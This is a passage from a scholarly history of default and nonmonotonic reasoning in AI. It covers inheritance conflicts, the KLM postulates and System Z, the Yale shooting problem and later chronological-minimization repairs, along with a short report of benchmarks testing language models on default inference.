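But specificity does not settle every conflict that people can settle. Reiter and Criscuolo considered John, an adult and a full-time student. Adults are typically employed, and full-time students typically are not. The example includes no rule that all students are adults, so it has the same form as the Nixon diamond, yet most people would assume that John has no job. Reiter and Criscuolo got that answer by adding an exception for full-time students to the rule about adults. Specificity also does not help when the rival extensions come from applying a single default at different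 times, as in the Yale shooting problem.

### Experts who disagree

By 1987 several inheritance systems handled both Clyde and Nixon acceptably but gave different results for other networks. Touretzky and colleagues, who had built some of these systems, described four issues on which the designers' intuitions clashed.

Researchers disagreed about what to do when specificity does not resolve a conflict. A credulous reasoner builds an extension for each side, while a skeptical one draws no conclusion. Even skeptics could disagree. Suppose that pacifists are normally anti-military, that football fans normally are not, and that Nixon is also a football fan. Horty's skeptical system draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, which removes the only argument that he is anti-military. It then concludes that he is not anti-military because he is a football fan. One can object that Nixon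 might still be a pacifist, so his view of the military should also remain in doubt.

Another disagreement was about preemption. Suppose that Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. In the network, African elephants are normally grey only because elephants are, and royal elephants are an exception to that rule. Under Touretzky's original definition, the conflict over Clyde's colour is unresolved, because "royal elephant" does not lie on the path that runs through "African elephant". Sandewall thought it obvious that Clyde is not grey, and proposed a more permissive definition that gives this result.

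Touretzky and colleagues replied with the example of George, who is both a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are normally men, men normally drink beer, and chaplains normally do not. The network has the same shape as the one for Clyde, so Sandewall's definition implies that George does not drink beer. Most readers will be less sure of that. The three researchers pointed out that one would want to know how much marines drink, and that the network has no link about this.

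This is a harder problem than telling Tweety from Nixon, because those two cases differ in a stated premise that a logic can take into account, while Clyde and George differ only in what the reader knows about elephants and marines. No definition that uses the network alone can satisfy both intuitions, and an argument over which definition is correct may really be about missing premises. Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best approach. They endorsed Sandewall's suggestion of a catalogue of problematic networks on which to compare systems, provided that someone also drew general lessons from it. Five years later, in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, Schlechta and Makinson (1992) still found problems in quite simple diagrams.

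### Postulates for default inference

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, a paper of 1990, observed that researchers had almost always described nonmonotonic reasoning by the property it lacks. They looked for properties that it should have. Write α ⇒ β for "if α, then normally β". Three of their postulates are

- And: from α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ β ∧ γ.
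- Or: from α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ, infer (α or β) ⇒ γ.
- Cautious Monotonicity: from α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, infer α ∧ β ⇒ γ.

Cautious Monotonicity is a weaker form of the classical rule that new premises never remove a conclusion. Under the weaker rule, a new premise is guaranteed not to remove conclusions only if it was already expected to be true.

The premises about Tweety are bird ⇒ flies, penguin ⇒ does not fly, and penguin ⇒ bird. Cautious Monotonicity, applied to the two penguin rules, gives

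penguin ∧ bird ⇒ does not fly.

Deriving the opposite conclusion from the bird rule in the same way would require bird ⇒ penguin, which is not among the premises. The specific rule therefore takes precedence without cancellation axioms or priorities. For Nixon, the same step would require that Quakers normally be Republicans or that Republicans normally be Quakers. Neither is given, so the case remains undecided.

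The other postulates, together with ordinary logic, yield a more surprising default, bird ⇒ not a penguin. The statement "if it is a penguin, it does not fly" is normally true of birds that are penguins and trivially true of birds that are not, so by Or it is normally true of birds in general. Since birds also normally fly, And implies that birds normally fly and, if they are penguins, do not fly. Both can hold only if the birds are not penguins. This is the extra default needed to keep Reiter and Criscuolo's representation normal.

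Kraus and colleagues also proved that their postulates fit a simple picture in which states of affairs are ordered from more to less normal, and α ⇒ β holds when β is true in all the most normal states where α is true. Logicians still use the postulates to check new systems, for example in *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) and *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (2026). The postulates rule out badly behaved logics without requiring agreement about George, but they do not establish which problems a logic answers correctly, as the correctness theorems that researchers on action later proved do.

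They are also weak. From bird ⇒ flies it does not follow that red birds normally fly, because nobody has stated that birds are normally red. Judea Pearl's System Z, also of 1990, fills this gap by computing a ranking of the rules:

1. A rule gets rank 0 if some situation fulfils both its "if" part and its "then" part without breaking any rule. A flying bird that is not a penguin does this for the bird rule.
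2. Set those rules aside and repeat the test with the rest, which gives rank 1, and so on. Every penguin breaks one of the three rules, so both penguin rules have to wait for rank 1.
3. A situation is as abnormal as the highest-ranked rule it breaks. One concludes whatever is true in all the least abnormal situations that fit the facts.

A penguin that does not fly breaks only the bird rule, which has rank 0, while a flying penguin breaks a rule of rank 1. Tweety therefore does not fly. A red bird that flies breaks no rule, so red birds fly. Both rules about Nixon have rank 0, and he breaks one of them either way, so no conclusion follows about him.

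System Z in effect computes the priorities that McCarthy had to supply by hand, but it cannot conclude that penguins have wings, even when given the rule that birds normally do. That rule gets rank 0. Tweety, a penguin, already breaks a rank 0 rule by not flying, and in System Z breaking a second rule of the same rank does not make the situation any more abnormal.

### Language models on the same patterns

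Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default inference, including the penguin case and the Nixon diamond. They scored the answers against expert judgements in the literature. On the patterns they considered uncontroversial, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 96.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that scored above 75% scored 11 points lower on average when told to reason step by step before answering.

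High scores on such questions can be misleading. The models were right 80.5% of the time on average when asked whether "Tweety flies" may be inferred defeasibly from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", or when asked similar questions. They were right only 25.1% of the time when asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, which it does not. Many seem to have answered yes to both questions or treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". The experts' answers are also open to dispute. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments by Renée Elio and Jeffry Pelletier in which people often refused to apply a default to an individual known to be an exception to a different default.

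Those models are now old, and Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested newer ones in *DERELAB*. They gave the models rules about invented words and then revealed facts one at a time. When a new fact defeated a default conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model corrected its answer only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones, but the gap shrank to about one point when the model reasoned at length before answering. The benchmark's inheritance problems use only chains and trees, in which no class belongs directly to two others, so they include no disputed cases like George's.

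## The Yale shooting problem, 1985–1987

Puzzles such as George's make poor tests of a logic, because people disagree about the right answer. In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the logics of 1980 on an example whose answer seemed beyond dispute. They had first written it up in a Yale report in October 1985, and they published a revised version in a journal in 1987.

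Hanks and McDermott thought that research on nonmonotonic reasoning had split in two. Logicians studied the technical properties of the logics and mostly ignored practical problems. Researchers working on problems such as story understanding used default rules informally and hoped the logics would turn out to support them. Apart from Reiter and a few colleagues, hardly anyone had checked whether the logics did. Hanks and McDermott checked this for temporal projection, the task of inferring what will be true after a known series of actions.

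### Four axioms and three actions

In their notation, T(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and result(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e happens in s. Ab(f, e, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to e in s, that is, something about e happening in s makes f stop being true. They use four axioms.

1. T(Alive, S0). The victim is alive at the start.
2. For every s, T(Loaded, result(Load, s)). After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
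3. For every s, T(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ T(Dead, result(Shoot, s)). If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the victim dead, and it is an exception to the rule that the living stay alive.
4. For every f, e and s, T(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s)). This is McCarthy's version of inertia: a fluent that is true before an event is true after it, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

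Someone then loads the gun, waits and shoots, so that

S1 = result(Load, S0), S2 = result(Wait, S1), S3 = result(Shoot, S2).

No axiom mentions waiting. Hanks and McDermott meant it as a period in which nothing of interest happens, and they relied on axiom 4 to keep every fact unchanged during it. Later writers call the victim Fred, and he is a turkey in the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*.

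In classical logic, the axioms imply that the victim is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. They imply nothing about S2 or S3, because anything might be abnormal. Circumscription was supposed to remove that possibility by minimizing Ab.

### Two minimal models

Every model has at least one exception along this path. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shooting an exception for Alive. If it is not, axiom 4 makes the waiting an exception for Loaded.

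The expected model is built by working forward from S0, assuming at each step that everything is normal unless the axioms rule it out. The axioms allow Alive to be normal with respect to loading, so the victim is alive in S1, where the gun is loaded. They also allow both fluents to be normal with respect to waiting, so the victim is alive and the gun is loaded in S2. Axiom 3 then forces an exception, and the victim is dead in S3. The gun is still loaded in S3 in this model, because no axiom makes a shot empty it.

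One can also start at the end. Assume that Alive is normal with respect to the shooting. Axiom 3, read backwards, then implies that the gun is not loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 Loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. Nothing else needs to be abnormal, and the victim survives. Here are both models, with a further candidate in the last row:

| Model | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | Exceptions on the path |
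|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) |
| Gun unloads itself | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) |
| Victim dies while waiting | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | dead, loaded | Ab(Alive, Wait, S1), Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) |

The expected model and the one in which the gun unloads itself each have one exception, and neither model's set of exceptions contains the other's. Removing the exception for waiting from the second model only replaces it with one for the shooting, because the gun then stays loaded and axiom 3 applies. Both models are therefore minimal. Circumscription gives only what is true in both, which is that the victim is alive up to S2, the gun is loaded in S1, and the victim is either alive or dead in S3.

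A model in which the victim dies during the wait is not a third minimal model, even though the victim dies only once in it. Axiom 3 does not require the victim to be alive, so firing a loaded gun is an exception for Alive even when the target is already dead. This model therefore has the expected model's exception and one more. If the gun also unloads itself during the wait, the model has both exceptions for waiting, one more than the model in which only the gun changes, so it is not minimal either. If Hanks and McDermott had written "if the gun is loaded and the victim is alive" in axiom 3, firing at a corpse would not count as an exception, and there would be further minimal models in which the victim dies during the waiting or even during the loading.

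Counting exceptions instead of comparing sets would not produce the expected answer, because each model contains one exception. Counting can even favour the wrong answer. White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, uses a version in which firing also empties the gun, so the expected history contains two changes, the death and the emptying, while the history in which the victim survives contains only one.

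### The same result in default logic

Hanks and McDermott next kept the four axioms and replaced circumscription with a normal default:

: M ¬Ab(f, e, s) / ¬Ab(f, e, s)

The default rule lets one assume that any given fluent is normal with respect to any given event, if this is consistent. Hanks and McDermott did not test Reiter's own frame default, which has a different form. Two candidate sets of conclusions meet Reiter's definition of an extension.

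Suppose the guess is that Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) is the only exception on the path. The default applies to Loaded and Wait in S1, so the gun stays loaded. Axiom 3 then gives Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2), which blocks the default for the shooting. The result matches the guess.

If the guess is instead that Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) is the only exception, the default applies to Alive and Shoot in S2. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot be loaded in S2. By axiom 4, Loaded must therefore have been abnormal with respect to Wait in S1, which blocks the default for that case and confirms this guess too. The victim is dead in S3 in one extension and alive in the other, so the theory entails neither outcome.

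McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic gives the same two outcomes, so Hanks and McDermott could not attribute the problem to circumscription. They also ruled out the situation calculus as the cause. In the 1985 report they had used a simplified version of McDermott's temporal notation instead, and the problem appeared there too, in all three logics.

The two extensions surprised them. The Nixon diamond has two conflicting rules, but the shooting example has only one default, which conflicts with itself when applied at different times.

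### Assumptions in the order of time

Their diagnosis follows from how the two models are built. In both, assuming that one thing is normal leads to the conclusion that another is abnormal. Always making the earliest possible assumption of normality produces the expected model, while starting with the latest possible assumption and working backwards produces the model in which the gun unloads itself. People who expect the victim to die evidently make their assumptions in chronological order, so that abnormalities come as late as possible. Yoav Shoham, then also at Yale, called this criterion chronological minimality.

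Hanks and McDermott thought the criterion captured the simple idea that facts persist until something ends them, though they did not think it was right for every case. If several years passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded. They could find no way to express the criterion in the published logics. Circumscription compares sets of exceptions by inclusion, regardless of when the exceptions occur, and default logic has no way to control the order in which defaults apply.

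Two repairs already existed in draft. Shoham had designed a logic with the time order built in, and Lifschitz had extended circumscription to minimize a predicate one point at a time, in an order that the user specifies in a formula. Hanks and McDermott accepted that such methods could give the right answer, but objected that "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around." Circumscription had been attractive because the same simple operation was supposed to minimize predicates in the right way for every problem. Now a researcher would first decide which conclusions were reasonable, then find a criterion that selected them, and finally write a complicated axiom to express the criterion.

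Hanks and McDermott would have valued such an axiom more if one could derive unforeseen conclusions from it. In practice, working out what followed from circumscribing a theory of any substantial size was very hard. According to Mott, they complained in the journal version of their paper that people started with the conclusion they wanted and then checked whether circumscription produced it.

The objection is strong against a repair written for one story, but weaker against a rule such as "earlier assumptions first", which doesn't mention guns and can be tried on other stories. White, too, finds a preference for later changes ad hoc, and adds the more basic objection that the result of minimizing change depends on which fluents one takes as primitive, and the method provides no way to choose them.

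### What one counterexample could establish

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the nonmonotonic logics they had considered were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning." McCarthy, who read the 1985 report in January 1986, wrote to them that it raised important problems but that he was surprised by such general pessimism on so little evidence. In his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), he suggested that all three logics might work with rewritten axioms, for instance ones that treated causes as objects. He argued that a definite negative result would have to identify some general property of the reasoning that logic-based systems lack. Researchers had done this once before, by showing that common sense requires nonmonotonic reasoning and that classical logic is monotonic.

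McCarthy also rejected the report's claim that circumscription needs a single minimal model to be useful. In the Nixon diamond, circumscription leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist, but if Republicans are normally conservative, it can still conclude that he is conservative. This reply doesn't help with the shooting problem, because people think its premises settle whether the victim dies.

A hostile reviewer of the journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), showed that the problem depends on how situations are defined. Hanks and McDermott treated situations as stretches of time, so S1 and S2 are different even if the same facts hold in both. The reviewer instead defined a situation by whether the victim is alive or dead and whether the gun is loaded or unloaded, which gives only four situations. S1 is the one with the victim alive and the gun loaded. By axiom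 3, shooting is an exception in that situation whether or not anyone fires there. If waiting changes nothing, S2 is the same situation as S1, and the shot adds no new exception. If waiting unloads the gun, that adds an exception, so the model in which the victim survives is no longer minimal, and the death follows from the original four axioms.

A drawback of this reading is that one can no longer distinguish two times at which the same facts hold. But it supports the reviewer's verdict that the claim of inherent incapacity was "at best, unproved". The example did refute the narrower but still important expectation that McCarthy's inertia axiom together with minimal abnormality would solve the frame problem as it stood. The practical consequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a planner that reasoned this way could not confirm that loading, waiting and shooting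 is a plan for killing Fred.

Mott found a further reason for caution when he wrote the story as a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program derives that the victim dies. Mott could not say exactly why, but the form of his rules suggests an explanation. To determine whether the gun is loaded after the pause, Prolog searches for a rule by which something ended the loaded state. It finds none that applies, so it treats the gun as still loaded. Prolog applies the rules in one direction only, so it never infers from the victim's survival that the gun was empty.

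### McDermott leaves the logicist programme

McDermott, who had helped to invent one of the three logics, gave up on the wider programme behind them in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Logicism, as its critics called it, is the project of writing down in logic what people know before deciding how any program will use it. McDermott disputed its assumption that a large part of thinking is deduction. He argued that someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers what happened to the soda does more than deduce a conclusion from premises. He considered and rejected six defences of logicism, including the claim that nonmonotonic logic would supply what deduction lacks. He saw little choice but to start programming without first writing down a logical theory.

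The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed the paper with replies from other researchers. In his review of it, Reichgelt (1987) listed McDermott himself among the logicists, along with McCarthy and Hayes. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, half-jokingly compared him to a disillusioned Communist, though one too reasonable to become a fanatic on the other side.

Some critics thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987) thought the problems with logic went further than he had described. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, they wrote that he sounded like a child who has the reasons for disbelieving in Santa Claus but does not want to accept them. Hewitt (1986) called the analysis valuable but somewhat superficial in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft from December of that year.

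Doyle, who had worked with McDermott on the nonmonotonic logic of 1980, agreed with most of the criticism but not with the conclusion. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), he argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so an inference should be judged by whether it was rational to make. Most possible deductions are a waste of time, and which ones are worth making depends on the agent's aims as well as its beliefs. Doyle treated a default as a preference for making a certain assumption. McDermott had complained that nonmonotonic logic is uncomputable, since no general procedure can establish that something is consistent with what one believes. Doyle replied that these preferences are easy to compute once separated from the consistency test. He also thought that researchers should keep one part of logicism. Before writing a program, they should still describe the knowledge,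 desires and plans it is meant to have, even if logic alone is not enough for the description.

McCarthy defended the programme itself. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he granted that reasoning includes more than deduction and that serious problems remain even in toy worlds. He agreed with McDermott that some of the defences fail, such as the claim that the axioms belong to a theory about reasoning, because the theory they describe must also be sound. But he considered logic "the only game in town", and expected that anyone who devised another general way of expressing common sense would reintroduce most of logic.

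McCarthy replied briskly on the shooting problem, noting that formal nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old and that his own group had already produced two formalisms that solved the "Fred's death" problem. He added that McDermott might, with luck, find a harder problem that would take years to solve. This is a fair answer to the charge that logic cannot represent such reasoning at all. It does not answer the objection about custom-built repairs, because by McCarthy's own description both formalisms work by giving earlier events priority. Hanks and McDermott had already identified that criterion and had asked what a logic adds to it.

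### Was there a problem at all?

Hayes, who had defined the frame problem with McCarthy in 1969, said in January 1998 that the puzzle had never impressed him. He was speaking in an online discussion that Morgenstern chaired, the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*. He considered the unexpected model perfectly reasonable, mainly because the axioms contain no information about waiting. He argued that a person who knows nothing about an action should conclude that anything might happen, and the axioms allow that waiting may routinely unload guns. If we see someone load a gun and take it behind a curtain, and it later fails to fire, we conclude that someone unloaded it behind the curtain.

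Hayes agreed that waiting does not unload an ordinary gun, but he said we are confident of this because of what we know about guns. Bullets are solid, do not evaporate, and cannot pass through the metal around them. He imagined a gun that fires only if its wick is freshly soaked in acetone. This gun is ready after loading and kills when ready, but it stops being ready if one waits too long. The usual axioms do not distinguish it from an ordinary gun. Hayes wanted researchers to write down the missing knowledge instead of looking for a general principle of minimal change. He also thought that calling a shooting "abnormal" because it hurts someone was a misuse of the formal device.

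Hector Geffner, who had worked on causal approaches to defaults, replied with the principle from control theory that actions cannot affect the past. An unpredictable action from outside should not change what one believes about earlier times either. Minimizing abnormality violates this principle. If the story ends after the waiting, no exception is needed, and one can conclude that the gun is loaded in S2. If a later shot is added, one can no longer conclude this.

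Hayes answered that people revise their beliefs about the past all the time. Someone who finds a hot cup of coffee in an empty house infers that another person was there recently. He thought Geffner's principle applied to simulating the world forwards from a well-known state, not to drawing conclusions about it in general.

In both the coffee and curtain examples, someone observes a result and looks for its cause. The Yale story includes the shooting but no observation that the victim survived, so Geffner's principle still applies. Circumscription also doesn't treat waiting as an unknown action during which anything might happen. If it did, waiting might also kill the victim, but the victim is alive in S2 in both minimal models. Waiting may unload the gun, but only because a shot follows.

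The gun with the acetone wick is a better objection, because it shows that assuming inertia can lead to the wrong answer when relevant knowledge is missing. But such knowledge, once supplied, is meant to override a default. Adding an axiom that this gun is abnormal with respect to waiting removes the conclusion that it remains loaded.

Murray Shanahan, another researcher on logics of action, distinguished two things that are both called the "Yale shooting problem". The Yale shooting scenario is the story of loading, waiting and shooting. The Hanks–McDermott problem is the difficulty that certain solutions to the frame problem run into, and the scenario is one example of it. Shanahan argued that any solution to the frame problem should be able to handle the scenario.

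Hayes found this ambiguous. If "the scenario" meant the usual axioms, he did not accept that a solution must handle them, because he thought the example had shown that this way of writing axioms could not work. If it meant guns, bullets and time, he agreed, but thought that one would first have to describe solidity, containment and impact. Those additions would make the story more realistic but would not remove the need for inertia. A reasoner who knows that bullets cannot pass through metal must still conclude that, after a wait in which nobody touched the gun, the metal is intact and the bullet is still in the chamber.

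## Postponing change, and the stolen car and murder mystery puzzles

Hanks and McDermott had identified the expected Yale model as the one obtained by assuming that things are normal in order of time, so that exceptions come as late as possible. The first repairs, published between 1986 and 1988, built this criterion into a logic. Henry Kautz applied it to changes, Vladimir Lifschitz to abnormalities and Yoav Shoham to knowledge. Fred dies in all three logics, as expected, but Kautz ended his paper with a story about a parked car for which his logic gave the wrong answer.

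### Comparing histories by their first difference

Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, replaced situations with numbered instants. Clip(t, f) means that fact f, which was true at the previous instant, is false at t. Writing ⊕ for "one or the other but not both", his version of inertia is

Hold(t, f) → (Hold(t+1, f) ⊕ Clip(t+1, f))

A fact is clipped at an instant if it held at the previous instant but no longer holds. Ordinary circumscription would select a model if no other model's clippings were a proper subset of its own. Kautz also looked for minimal models but compared them differently. In his ordering, model M1 is at least as good as M2 if, for every clipping in M1, M2 has either the same clipping or an earlier one that M1 lacks. So if M1 is strictly better, the two models have the same clippings up to some instant, at which M1 has only a proper subset of M2's. Clippings after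 that instant don't affect the comparison, just as letters after the first difference between two words don't affect their alphabetical order.

In his version of the Yale story, John is alive and the gun is loaded at instant 1, and someone fires at instant 3. Firing a loaded gun kills John and empties the gun.

| History | Clippings at 2 | Clippings at 3 | Clippings at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | none | none | Loaded, Alive |
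| Gun unloads itself | none | Loaded | none |

The histories first differ at instant 3, where only the second has a clipping, so the first, expected history is better. The ordering does not count changes, so it does not matter that the expected history contains two and the second only one.

Kautz also wrote the ordering as a formula of second-order logic, which allows quantification over predicates, and used it to prove that John is dead at instant 4. McCarthy did the same for Shoham's ordering in *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986), explaining that the main reason to want a formula was to be able to reason by proof. Kautz's proof is still open to Hanks and McDermott's complaint that people start with the conclusion they want, because to apply his formula he had to supply the expected list of clippings and then verify that it was the right one.

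The ordering does not always produce a best model. Suppose we know only that the gun will be unloaded some day. For any model in which this happens at one instant, there is a better one in which it happens at the next. Kautz solved this by naming the unknown instant. The ordering compares only models that agree on what each name refers to, so a model can no longer be made better by postponing the event.

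### Testing one exception at a time

In *Pointwise Circumscription*, Lifschitz (1986) replaced the comparison of whole models with many local tests. Each test checks whether a predicate that is true at one point could be made false there. According to *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*, he had devised the method for a rather similar example from the blocks world. In the Yale problem, a point consists of a fluent, an event and a situation. The user specifies what else may change during a test. To favour late exceptions, the user lets later points vary while keeping earlier ones fixed.

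In the model in which the gun unloads itself, the only exception is for Loaded during the wait. Letting the gun stay loaded removes it. This adds an exception for Alive at the shot, which is allowed because the shot comes later, so the model fails the test. In the expected model, the only exception is for Alive at the shot. Removing it would require the gun to become unloaded during the wait. That would add an earlier exception, which is not allowed, so the expected model passes.

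### Minimizing knowledge

Shoham (1986), in *Chronological Ignorance*, minimized what is known instead of what changes. His logic prefers models in which one knows as little as possible for as long as possible. The symbol □ marks something one knows, and ◇ marks something that one's knowledge does not rule out. Tın and Akman (1997), in *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*, used his method for a version in which Mary loads the gun at time 0 and fires it at Fred at time 2. Their rule for staying alive is

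□(t, alive, Fred) ∧ ◇(t, ¬fires, Mary, gun) ∧ ◇(t, exists, air) → □(t+1, alive, Fred)

If one knows that Fred is alive, and does not know that Mary is firing or that there is no air, one knows that Fred is alive a moment later. Under a similar rule, one knows that the gun is still loaded unless one knows that something has emptied it.

The reasoning runs forward in time. We know that the gun is loaded at time 1, because Mary has just loaded it. We know of nothing that empties it at time 1, so we know that it is still loaded when Mary fires at time 2, and that Fred is dead at time 3. In the rival model, we know that something emptied the gun at time 1, although no premise requires this. The two models first differ at that point, and the logic rejects the rival because more is known in it there.

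The condition about air shows that Shoham was also trying to solve the qualification problem. One can assume there is air without proving it, and withdraw the conclusion if one learns there is none. His 1988 journal article, also called *Chronological ignorance*, covers a class of theories whose preferred models are in a sense unique and can be computed efficiently. This answered Hanks and McDermott's practical objection to circumscription.

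Minimizing knowledge and minimizing change give different results when the starting state is not fully known. Suppose someone fires a gun at Fred and nobody knows whether it was loaded. If Fred survives, nothing has changed. Kautz's ordering therefore favours his survival and implies that the gun was unloaded, since a loaded gun would have killed him. Plain circumscription has the same flaw. In Shoham's logic, the rule for staying alive does not apply, because the shot is known, and a rule that loaded guns kill does not apply either, because the gun is not known to have been loaded. The logic therefore correctly leaves Fred's fate open.

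### The stolen car

Kautz introduced his subject with the everyday example of sitting in his office and concluding that his car was in the car park, because he had left it there that morning. At the end of the paper, he imagined learning at instant 1000 that the car was gone.

The problem is easier to see with four instants. The car is in the car park at instant 1 and gone at instant 4, and nobody saw what happened in between.

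| Theft | Instant 1 | Instant 2 | Instant 3 | Instant 4 | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | parked | gone | gone | gone | at 2 |
| Middle | parked | parked | gone | gone | at 3 |
| Late | parked | parked | parked | gone | at 4 |

The early and late histories first differ at instant 2, where only the early one has a clipping, so the late one is better. The late history is also better than the middle one, since they first differ at instant 3, where only the middle one has a clipping. In this logic, it follows that the car was still there at instant 3 and disappeared just before its owner found out.

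Nothing in the story supports the conclusion that the car was stolen at the last moment. As Kautz pointed out, someone could have stolen it five minutes after it was parked. If the story spans 1,000 instants, the logic implies that the car was still there at instant 999. If the theft is equally likely in each of the 999 intervals between instants, the probability of that is about 0.1%.

Plain circumscription handles this story better. Each of the three histories has one clipping, and no history's set of clippings includes another's, so all three are minimal. Plain circumscription therefore concludes only that the car disappeared at some point, and correctly leaves the time open. The repair gives a specific time without any evidence for it.

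The other two logics give the same wrong answer. In pointwise circumscription, one can remove an early disappearance by replacing it with a later one, so only the last possible disappearance passes the test. In Shoham's logic, one has to know of a theft at some point, because otherwise the rule for parked cars would keep the car there. The preference for ignorance delays this knowledge as long as possible.

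Hanks and McDermott had warned that chronological minimality might be the wrong criterion in a richer formalism, but their example was a gun left for several years. Limiting how long a gun is assumed to stay loaded could handle that case. A time limit doesn't help with the stolen car, because the mistake comes from the observation at the end and occurs after three intervals as well as after 999.

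Naming the unknown instant, as Kautz does, would help. If one adds the premise that the car disappeared at instant c, histories with different values of c are no longer comparable, so the time of the theft stays open. But someone has to notice that the disappearance needs explaining and write the premise by hand, which is part of the reasoning the logic was supposed to do.

### The Stanford murder mystery

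By 1989 researchers had proposed many solutions to the Yale shooting problem. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) reported that further analysis, "most of it over coffee tables", had found technical flaws in most of these solutions. Both worked at Stanford University, and their test for the time-based solutions became known as the Stanford murder mystery.

Fred is alive in S0, and nobody knows whether the gun is loaded. Someone fires it at him, which leads to S1, and then waits, which leads to S2. In S2 Fred is dead. Any reader will infer that the gun was loaded and that the shot killed him.

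Under the axioms, firing a loaded gun leaves Fred dead, and every fluent, true or false, keeps its value unless there is an exception. Fred's death must therefore be an exception at one of the two steps.

| History | Gun in S0 | Fred in S1 | Fred in S2 | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shot kills him | loaded | dead | dead | Alive, at the shot |
| He dies during the wait | unloaded | alive | dead | Alive, at the wait |
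| He dies at the shot for no reason | unloaded | dead | dead | Alive, at the shot |

The gun has to be unloaded in the second history, because otherwise Fred would already be dead in S1. The third history is possible because the axioms make loaded guns lethal but don't rule out other causes of death.

Plain circumscription doesn't determine whether the gun was loaded, because all three histories are minimal under it. Preferring late exceptions selects the second history, in which Fred survives the shot and then dies during the wait for no particular reason. This implies that the gun was unloaded, the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

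The reverse preference, which makes exceptions come as early as possible, eliminates the death during the wait. But Baker and Ginsberg showed that it still doesn't establish that the gun was loaded, because the first and third histories have the same exception. It also fails on the original Yale problem, where it favours the history in which the gun unloads itself.

Baker and Ginsberg said that chronological approaches in general give the wrong answer. This is a little unfair to Shoham's logic if it uses Tın and Akman's rule for staying alive. Because the shot is known, the rule does not imply that Fred is alive in S1, so the logic does not falsely imply that he died during the wait. But it also fails to imply that the gun was loaded, which is the correct conclusion, because its rules lead from causes to effects and a death reported at the end adds no knowledge about the beginning.

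### Could the method be limited to prediction?

The Yale problem is one of temporal projection, while the stolen car and murder mystery puzzles call for postdiction, which is inferring earlier facts from a later observation. In projection, nothing known about a later time can require an exception at an earlier one, so it is safe to assume that each step is normal unless what came before it implies otherwise. In postdiction, a later observation can require an exception at some earlier step. The rule of postponing change then places that exception as close to the observation as the axioms allow.

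Kautz thought that ordering by time often works because causes come before their effects. He considered the inadequacy "ontological", meaning that a logic could not handle persistence properly without a richer theory of causation.

A defender of the method could restrict it to prediction and appeal to Geffner's principle that actions cannot affect the past. The method would then not apply to the stolen car puzzle, in which the owner has to revise a belief about the past.

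The restriction is a serious drawback. STRIPS could already work forwards from a known state, and so could a program by Hanks that computed how long facts persist, working from the earliest to the latest. Kautz presented his logic as a way of capturing what Hanks's program did. A logic limited to prediction can still be used to explain why such a program is right, and Kautz considered that worthwhile. But McCarthy had wanted general facts that a machine could use to answer any question, including questions about what must have happened earlier.

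Prediction is also hard to separate from postdiction, and Baker and Ginsberg thought it extremely unlikely that practical problems would allow a clear distinction between them. Suppose that after the murder someone fires the same gun at a second person. Predicting whether that person dies requires inferring from Fred's death whether the gun was loaded in S0. Nothing in the axioms makes a shot empty the gun, so if it was loaded then, it is still loaded and the second shot will also kill. Preferring late exceptions implies that the gun was unloaded, and therefore that the second person will survive.

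Even pure prediction can go wrong, as the example of firing a gun that may or may not be loaded showed. Amir's *Point-Sensitive Circumscription* cites a 1994 finding by Patrick Doherty and Witold Łukaszewicz that pointwise circumscription matches one standard version of chronological minimization only for problems without later observations. The two methods may therefore disagree outside prediction. By 1994 Sandewall had also identified the class of problems for which chronological minimization is provably correct.

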